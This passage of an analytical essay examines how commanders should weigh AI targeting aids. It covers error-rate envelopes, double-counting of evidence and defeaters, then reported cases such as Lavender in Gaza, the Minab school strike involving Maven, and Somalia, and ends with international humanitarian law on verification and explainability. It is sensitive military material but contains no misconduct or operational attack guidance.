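Testers could answer that the envelope needs more rows. This is often right, and separating towns from open ground was a large improvement. But the rows soon contain too few cases, as they did with combinations of weather and terrain. In the table, 12 marks in 1,000 were near markets and 8% were at dusk. If dusk is as common near markets as elsewhere, about one mark in 1,000 belongs to both groups, and the analysts would have to check roughly 100,000 marks to find 100 such cases. Adding rain as a third condition would require even more checks. Roth and Tolbert make the same point about life insurance. If the company insists on comparing a customer only with people identical to her in every way, it will find none.

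Statisticians can get further with *multicalibration*, which doesn't treat each combination as a separate row. A model gives every mark its own probability of being wrong, and engineers check these probabilities against many overlapping groups, such as towns, dusk and markets. If the model's average for a group differs from the share of that group's marks that were wrong, they correct the predictions for that group and check all the groups again. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the corrections eventually end if the groups aren't too small.

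Two models could pass all these checks and still disagree about many trucks. In Roth and Tolbert's method for resolving this, engineers take the cases where the models differ noticeably and split them into those where model A gives the higher probability and those where model B does. Within either set the two models' averages differ, so at least one model must be wrong, and engineers can use checked cases to find out which. They correct that model and repeat the comparison. Roth and Tolbert estimate that if the models are fairly accurate to begin with, about 34,000 checked cases would bring them within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. This rough estimate ignores constant factors and assumes that future cases come from the same source as the checked ones.

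The remaining 5% is a serious gap here because towns supplied 5% of the marks (50 of 1,000). Two models could therefore meet this standard and still disagree about every truck in every town. Testers could run the procedure on towns alone, but they would then need 34,000 checked marks from towns. Roth and Tolbert accept a limit of this kind. They think the reference class problem is manageable for someone responsible for a large number of predictions, but remains for any single prediction. A headquarters deciding whether to issue the aid is responsible for many predictions, while the commander looking at the truck is relying on one.

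More data also doesn't help with facts that nobody recorded, because testers can only break down an error rate by what is in their records. Today may be market day, for example, or the enemy may have requisitioned the town's bakery vans last week.

Philosophers who study knowledge face the same problem. *Reliabilism* holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, which is close to the idea that a commander may act on an aid with a good record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes an objection called the *generality problem*. For example, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and forms the belief that there is a maple tree outside. The process that produced this belief can be described as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each of these has its own success rate.

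One proposal is to narrow the class of cases until no further relevant fact would change the error rate. Critics reply that this may make being reliable the same as being right. The narrowest class could contain only trucks exactly like this one, filmed in identical conditions. The aid's error rate for that class would be either 100% or 0%, and anyone who knew which would already know whether the truck was military.

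The philosopher Alvin Goldman answers that people judge reliability all the time without solving this problem. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can tell that her method is reliable, even if they can't describe it. This seems right as long as she keeps shooting in roughly the same way and from the same places. Her record is much less help in predicting whether she will score from the far end of the court.

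### Counting the same evidence twice

The commander often has information to add to the aid's output. In the earlier calculation for the roads around the market town, the aid marked 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones out of every 1,000, so a marked vehicle had a 27% chance of being military. Suppose the commander also has an intercepted message about the truck, and that such messages exist for every military vehicle and a fifth of civilian ones, which makes them five times as likely if the truck is military.

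If the aid used only drone video, the message is new evidence. Of the vehicles it marked, all 18 military ones and about 10 of the 49 civilian ones would have a message like this. The truck is one of these 28, so the chance that it is military is about 65%. The odds have gone from 18:49 to 90:49. This assumes that whatever makes a civilian vehicle look military on video doesn't also make a message like this more likely.

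Now suppose that the aid had access to the intercepts and marked only vehicles with a message like this one, but still marked 18 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones out of every 1,000. All 67 have such a message, so learning that this truck has one doesn't change the 27% chance that it is military. A commander who multiplies the odds by five anyway counts the message twice and wrongly concludes that the truck is probably military. The opposite mistake is to ignore the message because of a wrong assumption that the aid had already used it.

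A commander can't tell from the error rates which calculation is right. Both aids detect 90% of military vehicles and wrongly mark 5% of civilian ones as military, so they would have identical rows in a reliability envelope.

Testers could find the answer by counting how often marks are right among vehicles with such a message, but they would need records of the commander's information as well as the aid's. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show why good calibration isn't a substitute for this count. Suppose the aid gives 10 trucks a 60% chance of being military, an analyst also gives 60% to 10 trucks, and six trucks on each list are military. Both are perfectly calibrated on these trucks. If five trucks are on both lists, all five could be military, or only one could be, with the other five on each list all military. The two 60% figures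 are the same in either case.

Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it always follows the same one except when one of them is certain. A commander who knows only how reliable each source is therefore can't be sure of gaining by combining them. For that, the sources need to be independent, or the commander needs to know how the two judgements vary together. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that combining judgements usually fails.

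### What a record of inputs can do

To use the intercepted message properly, the commander has to know whether the aid used it. A line on the screen that reads "drone video only, no intercepts" would be enough, without an account of how the network weighed the canvas against the axles. The example suggests that this kind of information, called provenance, may be the minimum a commander needs to know about a single output to combine it with other evidence. A commander with nothing to add could manage without it, if someone had measured the right error rate.

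The record has to be fairly complete. It may also list a message that was available to a language model but didn't affect its answer. A commander who leaves that message out, thinking the aid has already counted it, will be too cautious. Engineers can test for this by running the model again without the message and comparing the answers. A message can also be counted twice when the aid never used it. Suppose headquarters sent the drone because of the message, and an intelligence officer had already used it to raise the base rate for this truck from 2% to about 9%. The aid's mark then raises the probability to 65%. If the commander adds the message again, the result is 90%. So the commander also needs to know what sources their staff's estimates rely on.

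There is good evidence that people find this hard even when they know what information the aid used. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They learned in training that the AI used only the X-ray, and had to pass a comprehension test before starting. Agarwal and colleagues compared their estimates with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

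The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities didn't improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how the radiologists revised their estimates. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, where correct reasoning would have lowered them. They probably took a middling score as a second sign of disease, although they had already counted the same evidence in their own reading.

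Agarwal and colleagues didn't register this part of the analysis in advance, and other models might fit as well, but their accuracy result doesn't depend on this part. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people keep giving weight to their own first assessment even though the AI is often more accurate. But the double counting is what should worry a commander whose analysts have watched the same video as the aid.

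A better aid might not solve this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who always treats the AI's advice as independent of what they already know. If little of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, the advice helps. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, but a strong enough one improves them. With a large overlap, the person never benefits from seeing the advice, and it is better to leave the decision to the person or the AI alone. The paper also finds that the overlap stays about the same as an AI improves, if the AI keeps drawing on the same sources. This is a mathematical model, and real people may notice some of the overlap. For a targeting aid, the result is a reason to show the commander sources that their staff haven't used, and to let the software recalculate the probability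 when someone enters a new message.

### Facts that the aid did not have

The commander may also know something that counts against the aid's output. Philosophers call such a fact a *defeater*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes two main kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a belief is false. For example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. An *undercutting* defeater takes away the reason for a belief, though the belief may well be true, as when a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red and the superintendent explains that they are under red lights.

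If a patrol reports that the truck's driver is unloading onions for a market stall, the commander has a rebutting defeater. If the commander learns that the army sold several hundred old trucks to farmers last month, the defeater is undercutting, because a canvas cover and a double axle no longer distinguish army trucks from farm trucks. In the extreme case, the aid would now mark 90% of civilian trucks as well as 90% of military ones. A mark would then no longer be evidence that the truck is military, and the chance that it is would fall from 27% to the base rate of 2%.

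The commander can use the patrol's report without knowing how the aid works. This resembles the exception in Peng and colleagues' theorem, where a person who is certain can safely overrule the other source. Undercutting defeaters are harder to use, because the commander has to know what the output depended on to see that a fact is relevant. Every officer in the district may know that tractors have churned up the farmyards, but none has a reason to mention it unless they know the aid responds to mud. A record of inputs helps the commander spot problems with sources, such as a camera they know is out of alignment. To spot problems with particular features, they need a heat map, a counterfactual, or a tester who anticipated the problem.

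Some failure regions are undercutting defeaters that testers found in advance. In a well-known example, Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns that look real from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and correctly believes it is a barn. Most philosophers would say he doesn't know this, because he would have believed the same about any of the fakes. If someone had told him about the fakes, he would have stopped trusting his eyes there. An army that puts out decoy tanks creates the same problem for an aid.

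A defeater can also be misleading. The encyclopedia describes a witness who sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says he was abroad and his twin brother was in the library. Her claim sounds like a strong objection, but she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Similarly, a villager who insists the truck belongs to his cousin may be telling the truth or protecting the soldiers inside. The commander has to judge the source of a defeater as well as the sources behind the aid's output.

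Finer envelopes and case-level reasons become more alike as both improve. Some reliabilists would treat a defeater as a change of reference class, so that after the sale the relevant group is marks on canvas-covered trucks since the army began selling them. An explanation can define a group in the same way. Analysts could sort their 1,000 checked marks by where most of the heat map's colour fell, and count the errors among marks that depended mainly on the ground. "The aid relied on the mud" would then be both a reason for a mark and a row in the error table. Explanations can also show which rows are worth including. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the absurd class of beliefs that someone forms while wearing green socks. Socks don't affect eyesight, and testers need some idea of what affects an aid before they can leave out similarly irrelevant groups.

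In practice the two still differ, because a reason can be useful the first time something happens. Nobody has checked any marks made since the army sold its trucks, so there is no error rate for them. A commander who knows about the sale, and knows that the aid relies on canvas and axles, can still see that its marks have become weaker evidence, but not how much weaker. Until analysts check some marks made after the sale, the commander can only put the chance that the truck is military somewhere between 2% and 27%.

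## Which kind of knowledge was missing in recent strikes?

Armies publish very little about how they chose particular targets, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officers and officials. In two recent cases, these sources have said enough for outsiders to ask what commanders and analysts knew and what else they could have learned in time.

### Gaza: the Lavender reports

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Israeli site Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said the army used a program named Lavender to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army did not require officers to check why the program had marked someone, or to look at the raw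 intelligence. One officer usually spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. Another, whom Common Dreams quotes as B., said a human had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denied this in a reply to the Guardian, saying it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said the result is not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

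The two accounts could both be partly true. The IDF described its rules, while Abraham's sources described what officers did, and in the first weeks of a war people may not follow a sensible rule. An intelligence officer quoted in Ynetnews said superiors were always pressing for more targets. But the accounts conflict about the software, because Abraham's sources described a program that marks people as suspected militants, and the IDF says none of its systems do that. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully check such reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Still, Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

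### What the 90% measured

Abraham's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. That figure comes from a check made about two weeks into the war, according to a longer extract from his report posted on iSideWith, a voting-advice site. Intelligence staff reviewed by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. Officers had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool until then, but after the check the army let them adopt its lists automatically.

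If this is accurate, the 90% is the share of marks that were right, which already accounts for the base rate and is the figure an approving officer needs. If the staff had checked 300 people and confirmed 270, the 95% interval would run from about 86% to 93%, and between 2,600 and 5,200 of 37,000 marked people would be wrongly marked. This assumes that Lavender kept selecting people in the same way after the check. If the army later accepted weaker matches to get more targets, the share of wrong marks would have risen, and the old sample wouldn't show it.

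The figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct and what evidence they used. The program was supposed to mark members of Hamas's military wing, but the staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A ministry clerk could therefore have counted as a correct mark. If the staff relied on the same phone records as the program, they would have tended to confirm its mistakes.

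Even with a reliable 90% accuracy figure for Lavender, an officer wouldn't have known much about one particular man. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people it marked, Lavender might have marked 800 from several independent sources and been right about 98% of them, and marked the other 200 from phone contacts alone and been right about 58%. Its overall accuracy would be 90%. An officer who knew only that figure would treat both groups alike, although about two in five people in the smaller group would have been marked by mistake.

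The army could have found a gap like this with the check it had already made, if the staff had recorded what each mark was based on. A random sample of 300 would have included about 60 people from the smaller group, enough to tell 58% from 98%. The officers had some system understanding, since they knew the program sometimes marked people with a loose connection to militants or none, and they had an average error rate. They had no envelope showing which marks were weak, and no reason to look at why the program had marked this particular man. Their 20-second check could only catch women marked by mistake.

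Officers could have spent longer on each mark. Ten minutes on each of 37,000 people comes to about 6,200 hours, or roughly ten 12-hour shifts for each of 50 officers. Ten minutes may not be enough for a proper check, but it is enough to see that a mark depends on one phone number and to ask whether the phone has changed hands. According to Abraham, the army usually bombed people in their homes at night, with their families present, and used other software to learn when they had come home. The strike was urgent once a person was home, but officers could have examined the grounds for the mark days earlier.

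### Minab: how a school stayed on a target list

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Saturday is the start of the Iranian school week. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, count at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

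Satellite images show that in 2013 the building stood in the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017.

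The US government has been much less clear about the strike. President Trump first suggested that Iran could be to blame. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to it, but doubted that anyone could write a conclusive report. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been hit.

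The explanation for the strike comes from unnamed people, though several news organisations have found sources who agree. People briefed on a preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives the same account, citing two sources. According to Just Security, the agency had not updated the building's label since it belonged to the base.

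The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises press reports on the inquiry, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Reviewers looked at the site several more times without updating the record.

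A second chance to catch the error came just before the war. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen of CNN reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

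### Did Maven choose the school?

Accounts of the software's part in the strike differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who say that the Guard compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that people had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on misidentified people in 2021.

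Six months later, Bloomberg published an investigation that gave AI a larger role. According to a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review named flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. The headline claims more than this, because AI is one cause among several and the Pentagon itself had published nothing. Another summary, *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), identifies the AI system as Maven.

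Nobody has publicly established what the language model inside Maven did. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he didn't know what role Claude had played (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*). CBS News could not verify whether the military had used Claude in this strike.

The accounts are easier to reconcile if Maven worked on a list that people had made. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a conference in March that Maven combined information on enemy positions into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike a given target, and suggested weapons and lines of attack. Software that matches units and weapons to a target starts from a target that has already been chosen. Maven could have suggested the right missile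 for a building that should never have been on the list, and the mistake would have led to a strike sooner.

### What each kind of knowledge would have shown

Maven's detection rates, which are poor in bad weather, don't help explain the Minab strike. The building was where the record put it, but its label was wrong, so even an image-recognition system that found every building would not have caught the error. A performance envelope would have been useful only if it covered the whole chain, including the target database.

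Testers could measure that part of the chain by comparing a random sample of target records with recent images and public maps and counting how many described the site wrongly. But even a low average error rate would give only limited reassurance. The US hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By the rule of three, if 300 checked records had contained no errors, up to ten of those 1,000 sites could still have been mislabelled. Counting errors separately by the age of the record would have been more useful, since errors would be expected to cluster in old records.

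System understanding would have changed how a commander read the file. A commander who knew that analysts' notes in other tools never reached the target database would not have taken the lack of a recorded objection as a sign that nobody objected. Senator Kaine (2026) raised the site's repeated revalidation in a letter to the defence secretary. That revalidation would also have looked less reassuring to a commander who knew that the reviewers might have been reading the same old record.

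Of the case-level explanations, a heat map or a language model's written reasoning would probably have made things worse. Given a record labelled "naval facility", a model could easily have written a sensible paragraph about why a naval facility mattered. Provenance would have helped. According to The Decoder, The New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old, so one line with the date of the latest image might have been enough to make someone look again.

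If CNN's sources are right, some of this information reached the commanders. The warnings were undercutting defeaters, which gave reason to doubt the records but didn't show what had changed at any one site. The analyst's note was a rebutting defeater, which gave evidence that the record for this building was wrong, but it was in the wrong system. A general warning attached to many targets is easy to dismiss because most old records are probably still correct. A commander who read "an analyst believes this is now a school" would have found it much harder to go ahead.

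There seems to have been time to check the targets. Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers normally go over fixed targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and senators wrote in a July letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war (U.S. Senate, 2026). Spending half an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. The reported failure to update everything suggests that the list was far longer than 1,000 targets, that each check took more than half an hour, or that too few people were available. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

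Commanders could also have postponed the targets that nobody had rechecked. They may have feared losing surprise, because ships and people leave a base once a war starts. That is a reason to strike a real naval base quickly, but a building whose use was in doubt could be checked with a quick search of public information. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

Software might well have done better than the human reviewers here, as Albergotti argues. But his sources say reviewers commonly request a computer comparison of old and new images only after noticing something odd at a site, and reviewers with an old record had little reason to request one. Running the comparison on every fixed target would remove the need for a reviewer to notice something first. It would also produce many false alarms for people to check, since buildings change for all sorts of reasons.

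### What changed afterwards

An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the Pentagon's inquiry report in April, according to lawmakers, but the Pentagon had still not released it by 20 September. CNN's sources also say the military never ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the images and intelligence about a strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage and could not run alongside it.

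The delay also affects knowledge of later strikes. Interviews with the people involved could have helped commanders who were still attacking targets in Iran, but Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews, the sources say. Each thorough assessment also checks one output, and an army that skips these assessments can't count how often its target list is wrong.

There is little public evidence that Central Command has changed its procedures. In July, 25 senators were still asking for a plan to prevent a repeat. Kaine asked what formal procedure an analyst has for reporting a concern about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards. Both questions concern the link that failed in 2019. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents after the press reports in June. Some targeting experts want software to compare target records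 with public services such as Google Maps and report any mismatch to a person. This could have flagged the school without anyone having to explain a neural network. But it would have been one more warning, and commanders in a hurry had reportedly already proceeded despite warnings.

### Somalia: did the first version of Maven reduce harm?

A single strike can show how an error got through, but not whether an aid makes strikes safer overall. Shabibi, in a study for Airwars, tries to answer that question for Somalia, where the military introduced Maven at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. Maven's models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, so the terrain, at least, should have resembled their training data.

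The number of American strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so the study examines what happened to civilian harm after the software arrived. In the version published in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

That conclusion is better supported than any claim that Maven caused the rise, because other things changed at about the same time. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Some of the later strikes may have been carried out without the software, since special operators there disconnected it for a time. The same gap in the records also makes it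 hard for the Pentagon's supporters to show that Maven helped.

A better test would compare the civilians killed in strikes that used Maven with those killed in strikes that didn't, in the same months and districts. The Pentagon would have to disclose which strikes used Maven and investigate the deaths well enough for the counts to be reliable. It has not yet released even the results of its second review of the 2019 strike on the farm labourers in Syria.

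## Does the law of armed conflict ask for reasons or for reliability?

The Minab strike led lawyers to argue about what the officers who approved it had a duty to check. The answer depends on international humanitarian law, the rules that govern how armed forces fight. Its main modern treaty on attacks, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), has no rule about explanations and sets no maximum error rate, so lawyers have to work out what a commander must know about an AI aid from more general duties.

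### The rules and the states they bind

Four articles of the Protocol matter most here.

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | Find out whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all of its uses | The state, before it adopts the weapon |
| 50 | Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | Anyone deciding on an attack |
| 51 | Launch no indiscriminate attack, such as one that is not aimed at a specific military target, or one likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain | Commanders and troops |
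| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians | Those who plan or decide on an attack |

Article 50 would protect the driver of the truck beside the farm. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools, which probably include a farm truck.

More than 170 states have ratified the Protocol, including the United Kingdom, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but customary law still binds them. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Just Security counts the duty to verify targets as custom. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) reports that lawyers disagree about whether states outside the Protocol must hold the formal reviews that Article 36 requires.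 Kwik and Van Engers point out that a weapon incapable of distinguishing soldiers from civilians is unlawful whether or not anyone has reviewed it, so every state has an interest in finding out whether its weapons can make that distinction.

Article 36 may not cover a decision aid. Natali Gbele notes a debate over whether such software is a means or method of warfare in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). If it isn't, a state could issue the truck aid without a legal review, and the protection of civilians would depend mostly on the duty to verify each target.

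### How sure does a commander have to be?

Courts judge commanders by what they could reasonably believe at the time. The classic case is the German general Lothar Rendulic, who ordered his troops to devastate northern Norway as they retreated in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue them. The Soviets did not pursue them, and an American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that he might have been wrong about the military need. It still acquitted him on that charge because the situation, as it looked to him, justified the decision.

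According to Just Security, the United States reads the law of armed conflict as including a reasonable commander standard, under which an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. A sincere but negligent belief isn't enough.

Reliability information therefore matters legally, because it changes what a commander can reasonably believe. Taken at face value, the truck's score of 80% leaves one chance in five that the truck is civilian. A commander who has seen the test results and knows the area knows that, at the edge of this village, only about one mark in twenty is correct. That commander would find it very hard to defend a strike based on the mark alone.

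It is harder to say whether one chance in five counts as doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the idea that the law sets a fixed threshold of certainty, partly because armed forces don't choose targets that way. If they are right, 80% certainty might be enough to attack a truck that seems about to ram a checkpoint, but not a parked truck that will still be there in ten minutes.

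The confidence score also has to be well calibrated. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* warns that decision-makers who give too much weight to vague or incorrect analysis may reach wrong conclusions about how certain an identification is. A badly calibrated score makes this mistake more likely because it looks like a measurement.

Under this standard, a commander who has never heard that the aid does badly under trees is in a better legal position than one who has, so an army could protect its commanders by telling them less. Gbele cites a report for the Yugoslavia tribunal on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign that makes such protection harder. Under that report, commanders have to set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets and use the available technical means to identify them. Not knowing about the aid's weakness under trees is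 therefore a poor defence if the commander could have learned of it by asking the testers.

### Checking the evidence, the aid or both

In Article 57, "feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances, including the time, information and equipment available. Gbele argues that the duty in the article covers both the target and the decision aid. In her view, a human decision is not enough if opaque or insufficiently validated software produced or filtered the information behind it.

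The commander in the example has a few minutes, which is enough time to send the drone round again, look at the video without the box, or ask whether a patrol is nearby, but not to test the aid. Testers have to do that months earlier, and the commander must then compare the truck's surroundings with the conditions they tested. So "everything feasible" seems to include both checks, though different people have to make them at different times.

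The evidence check also has to be independent of the aid. If the commander only sends the drone round again and waits for the aid to mark the truck a second time, the second mark adds very little, because anything that misled the aid the first time is probably still there.

Knowing that an aid is reliable doesn't make the evidence check unnecessary. On the supply road, 95% of marks are right, but Article 57 still requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify the target. If another pass takes two minutes and the truck is staying where it is, the commander should make it. If the truck is about to disappear into a tunnel, another pass may not be feasible, and then the 95% matters a great deal.

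Gbele asks whether relying on an opaque but thoroughly validated aid can satisfy the duty to verify, but she doesn't settle the question.

### Is an opaque system unlawful?

Kwik and Van Engers, writing about weapons, find no explicit ban on opaque AI, but argue that a fully opaque weapon makes several duties so hard to fulfil that using it could break the law. Their analysis excludes decision-support software, so their argument applies to the truck aid only by extension.

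Kwik and Van Engers begin with the review a state conducts before adopting a weapon. They consider a weapon unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave in an unforeseeable way. For most weapons, reviewers can judge this from accuracy. The Yugoslavia tribunal regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because nobody could aim it at specific targets in Zagreb, and seeing this didn't require an explanation of any single rocket's path. Opaque AI is harder to review because it may work well on test data and then fail on something the testers never imagined. But Kwik and Van Engers also say that the law doesn't require perfect accuracy, and they urge governments to consider what numerical standard of reliability would be acceptable. A strict standard would be hard to confirm, because the rule of three applies separately to each set of conditions.

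They don't ask for explanations at the moment of attack. A commander without technical expertise can't trace an algorithm then, and they think expecting it would probably be unreasonable. The commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in that situation, including how weather, other people nearby and enemy countermeasures may affect it. They suggest that reviewers pass on the weaknesses they find, along with simple rules about when not to use the weapon. After a Patriot missile battery shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, investigators found that nobody had looked properly for weaknesses during design, so the operators didn't know about them. This is an argument for listing the conditions in which a system fails.

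The strongest case for explanations rests on states' duties after an attack to investigate violations, prevent them from happening again and punish serious ones. If the truck turns out to belong to a farmer, investigators who can't find out why the aid marked it can't fix the fault or warn other units with the same software.

It may also be impossible to blame anyone for the aid's mistake. Kwik and Van Engers discuss Michael Coscia, an American trader whose algorithm manipulated markets with false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked programmers for that function. A commentator they cite doubts that a court would have convicted him if he had only told the algorithm to maximise profit and it had learned to place false orders by itself. A commander could similarly say that nobody could have foreseen the aid's mistake.

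This argument is weaker when the commander has good information about how often and where the aid fails. A commander who approved the strike after reading that the aid wrongly marks a quarter of civilian trucks under trees could foresee the mistake, even if nobody ever learns that the mud caused it. Kwik and Van Engers' example of wind supports this. If a gust blows a missile into an apartment block, the law still treats the person who launched it as having caused the damage. Investigators can often assign blame from the error rates, though they need to know the cause to repair the aid.

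### Minimum standards for both

Two years later, in *Performance or Explainability* (2023), Kwik and Van Engers considered the choice between a model that makes fewer errors and one that people can understand better. According to the Asser Institute's summary, *New publication* (2024), they derive four tenets from the law, drawing on rules such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise risk to civilians. They conclude that the law sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that performance should come first once a system meets both.

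Suppose an army requires that the truck aid wrongly mark at most 10% of civilian trucks under trees, and that investigators can find out afterwards what drove any mark. It has three candidates (the figures are invented):

- A simple model that anyone can read wrongly marks 14%.
- A neural network with well-tested heat maps wrongly marks 8%.
- Another network wrongly marks 5%, but no method gives a usable account of its outputs.

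The simple model fails on performance and the last network fails on explainability, so the army should choose the network with heat maps. It should still choose that network if developers improve the simple model to 9%. The simple model is easier to understand, but explainability beyond the required minimum doesn't count in a system's favor.

Requiring minimum levels of performance seems sensible, because fewer errors mean fewer dead civilians, and explaining an error doesn't undo the deaths it caused. But it depends on testers measuring performance under the right conditions. Li and colleagues found that the network with the best test score can be one that relies on a shortcut, and explanations could reveal that such scores are misleading. The rule also leaves open who sets the minimums, and the guidance that Kwik and Van Engers derive is qualitative. Rudin would add that choosing between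 reasons and reliability is often unnecessary for well-organised data.

### Boothby and the limits in the manual

In his Lieber Institute article, William Boothby poses ten questions and answers several of them only tentatively. He thinks states will probably treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and that the required level will depend on what a system does and what happens if it fails. On his scale from zero to ten, a system that helps decide on the use of a nuclear weapon might need a ten, and most systems involved in the use of force would need a high score. National policy would set the thresholds, and reviewers would apply them to each system.

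On this view, test results can be enough if the tests resemble the real use. Boothby wants testers to reproduce the type, sources and quantity of data the system will receive, as well as the tasks it will carry out. If the army later uses the system in other circumstances, it needs new legal advice. He also wants testers to have a complete list of everything that can make the system go wrong, from hacking to software that tells users what they want to hear. That is probably impossible, as Kwik and Van Engers cite computer scientists who say nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail.

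Boothby also suggests that commanders may assume an issued system is lawful within its stated limits. If the aid's documents clear it for open roads only, the truck under trees is outside the limits, and the commander can't rely on the review. If they clear it for "rural terrain in daylight", the truck is inside the limits, and the commander may lawfully use the aid. But permission to use the aid doesn't prove that this truck is military, so the commander must still verify the target under Article 57. A vague limit like "rural terrain" also doesn't identify the failure region that matters most here. The usefulness of Boothby's assumption therefore depends on how precise the limits are.

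He also doubts that a ban on unexplained systems would hold. He expects a state fighting for its survival to pursue any technology that gives it a significant advantage, whatever some lawyers think.

### Good-faith reliance on bad data

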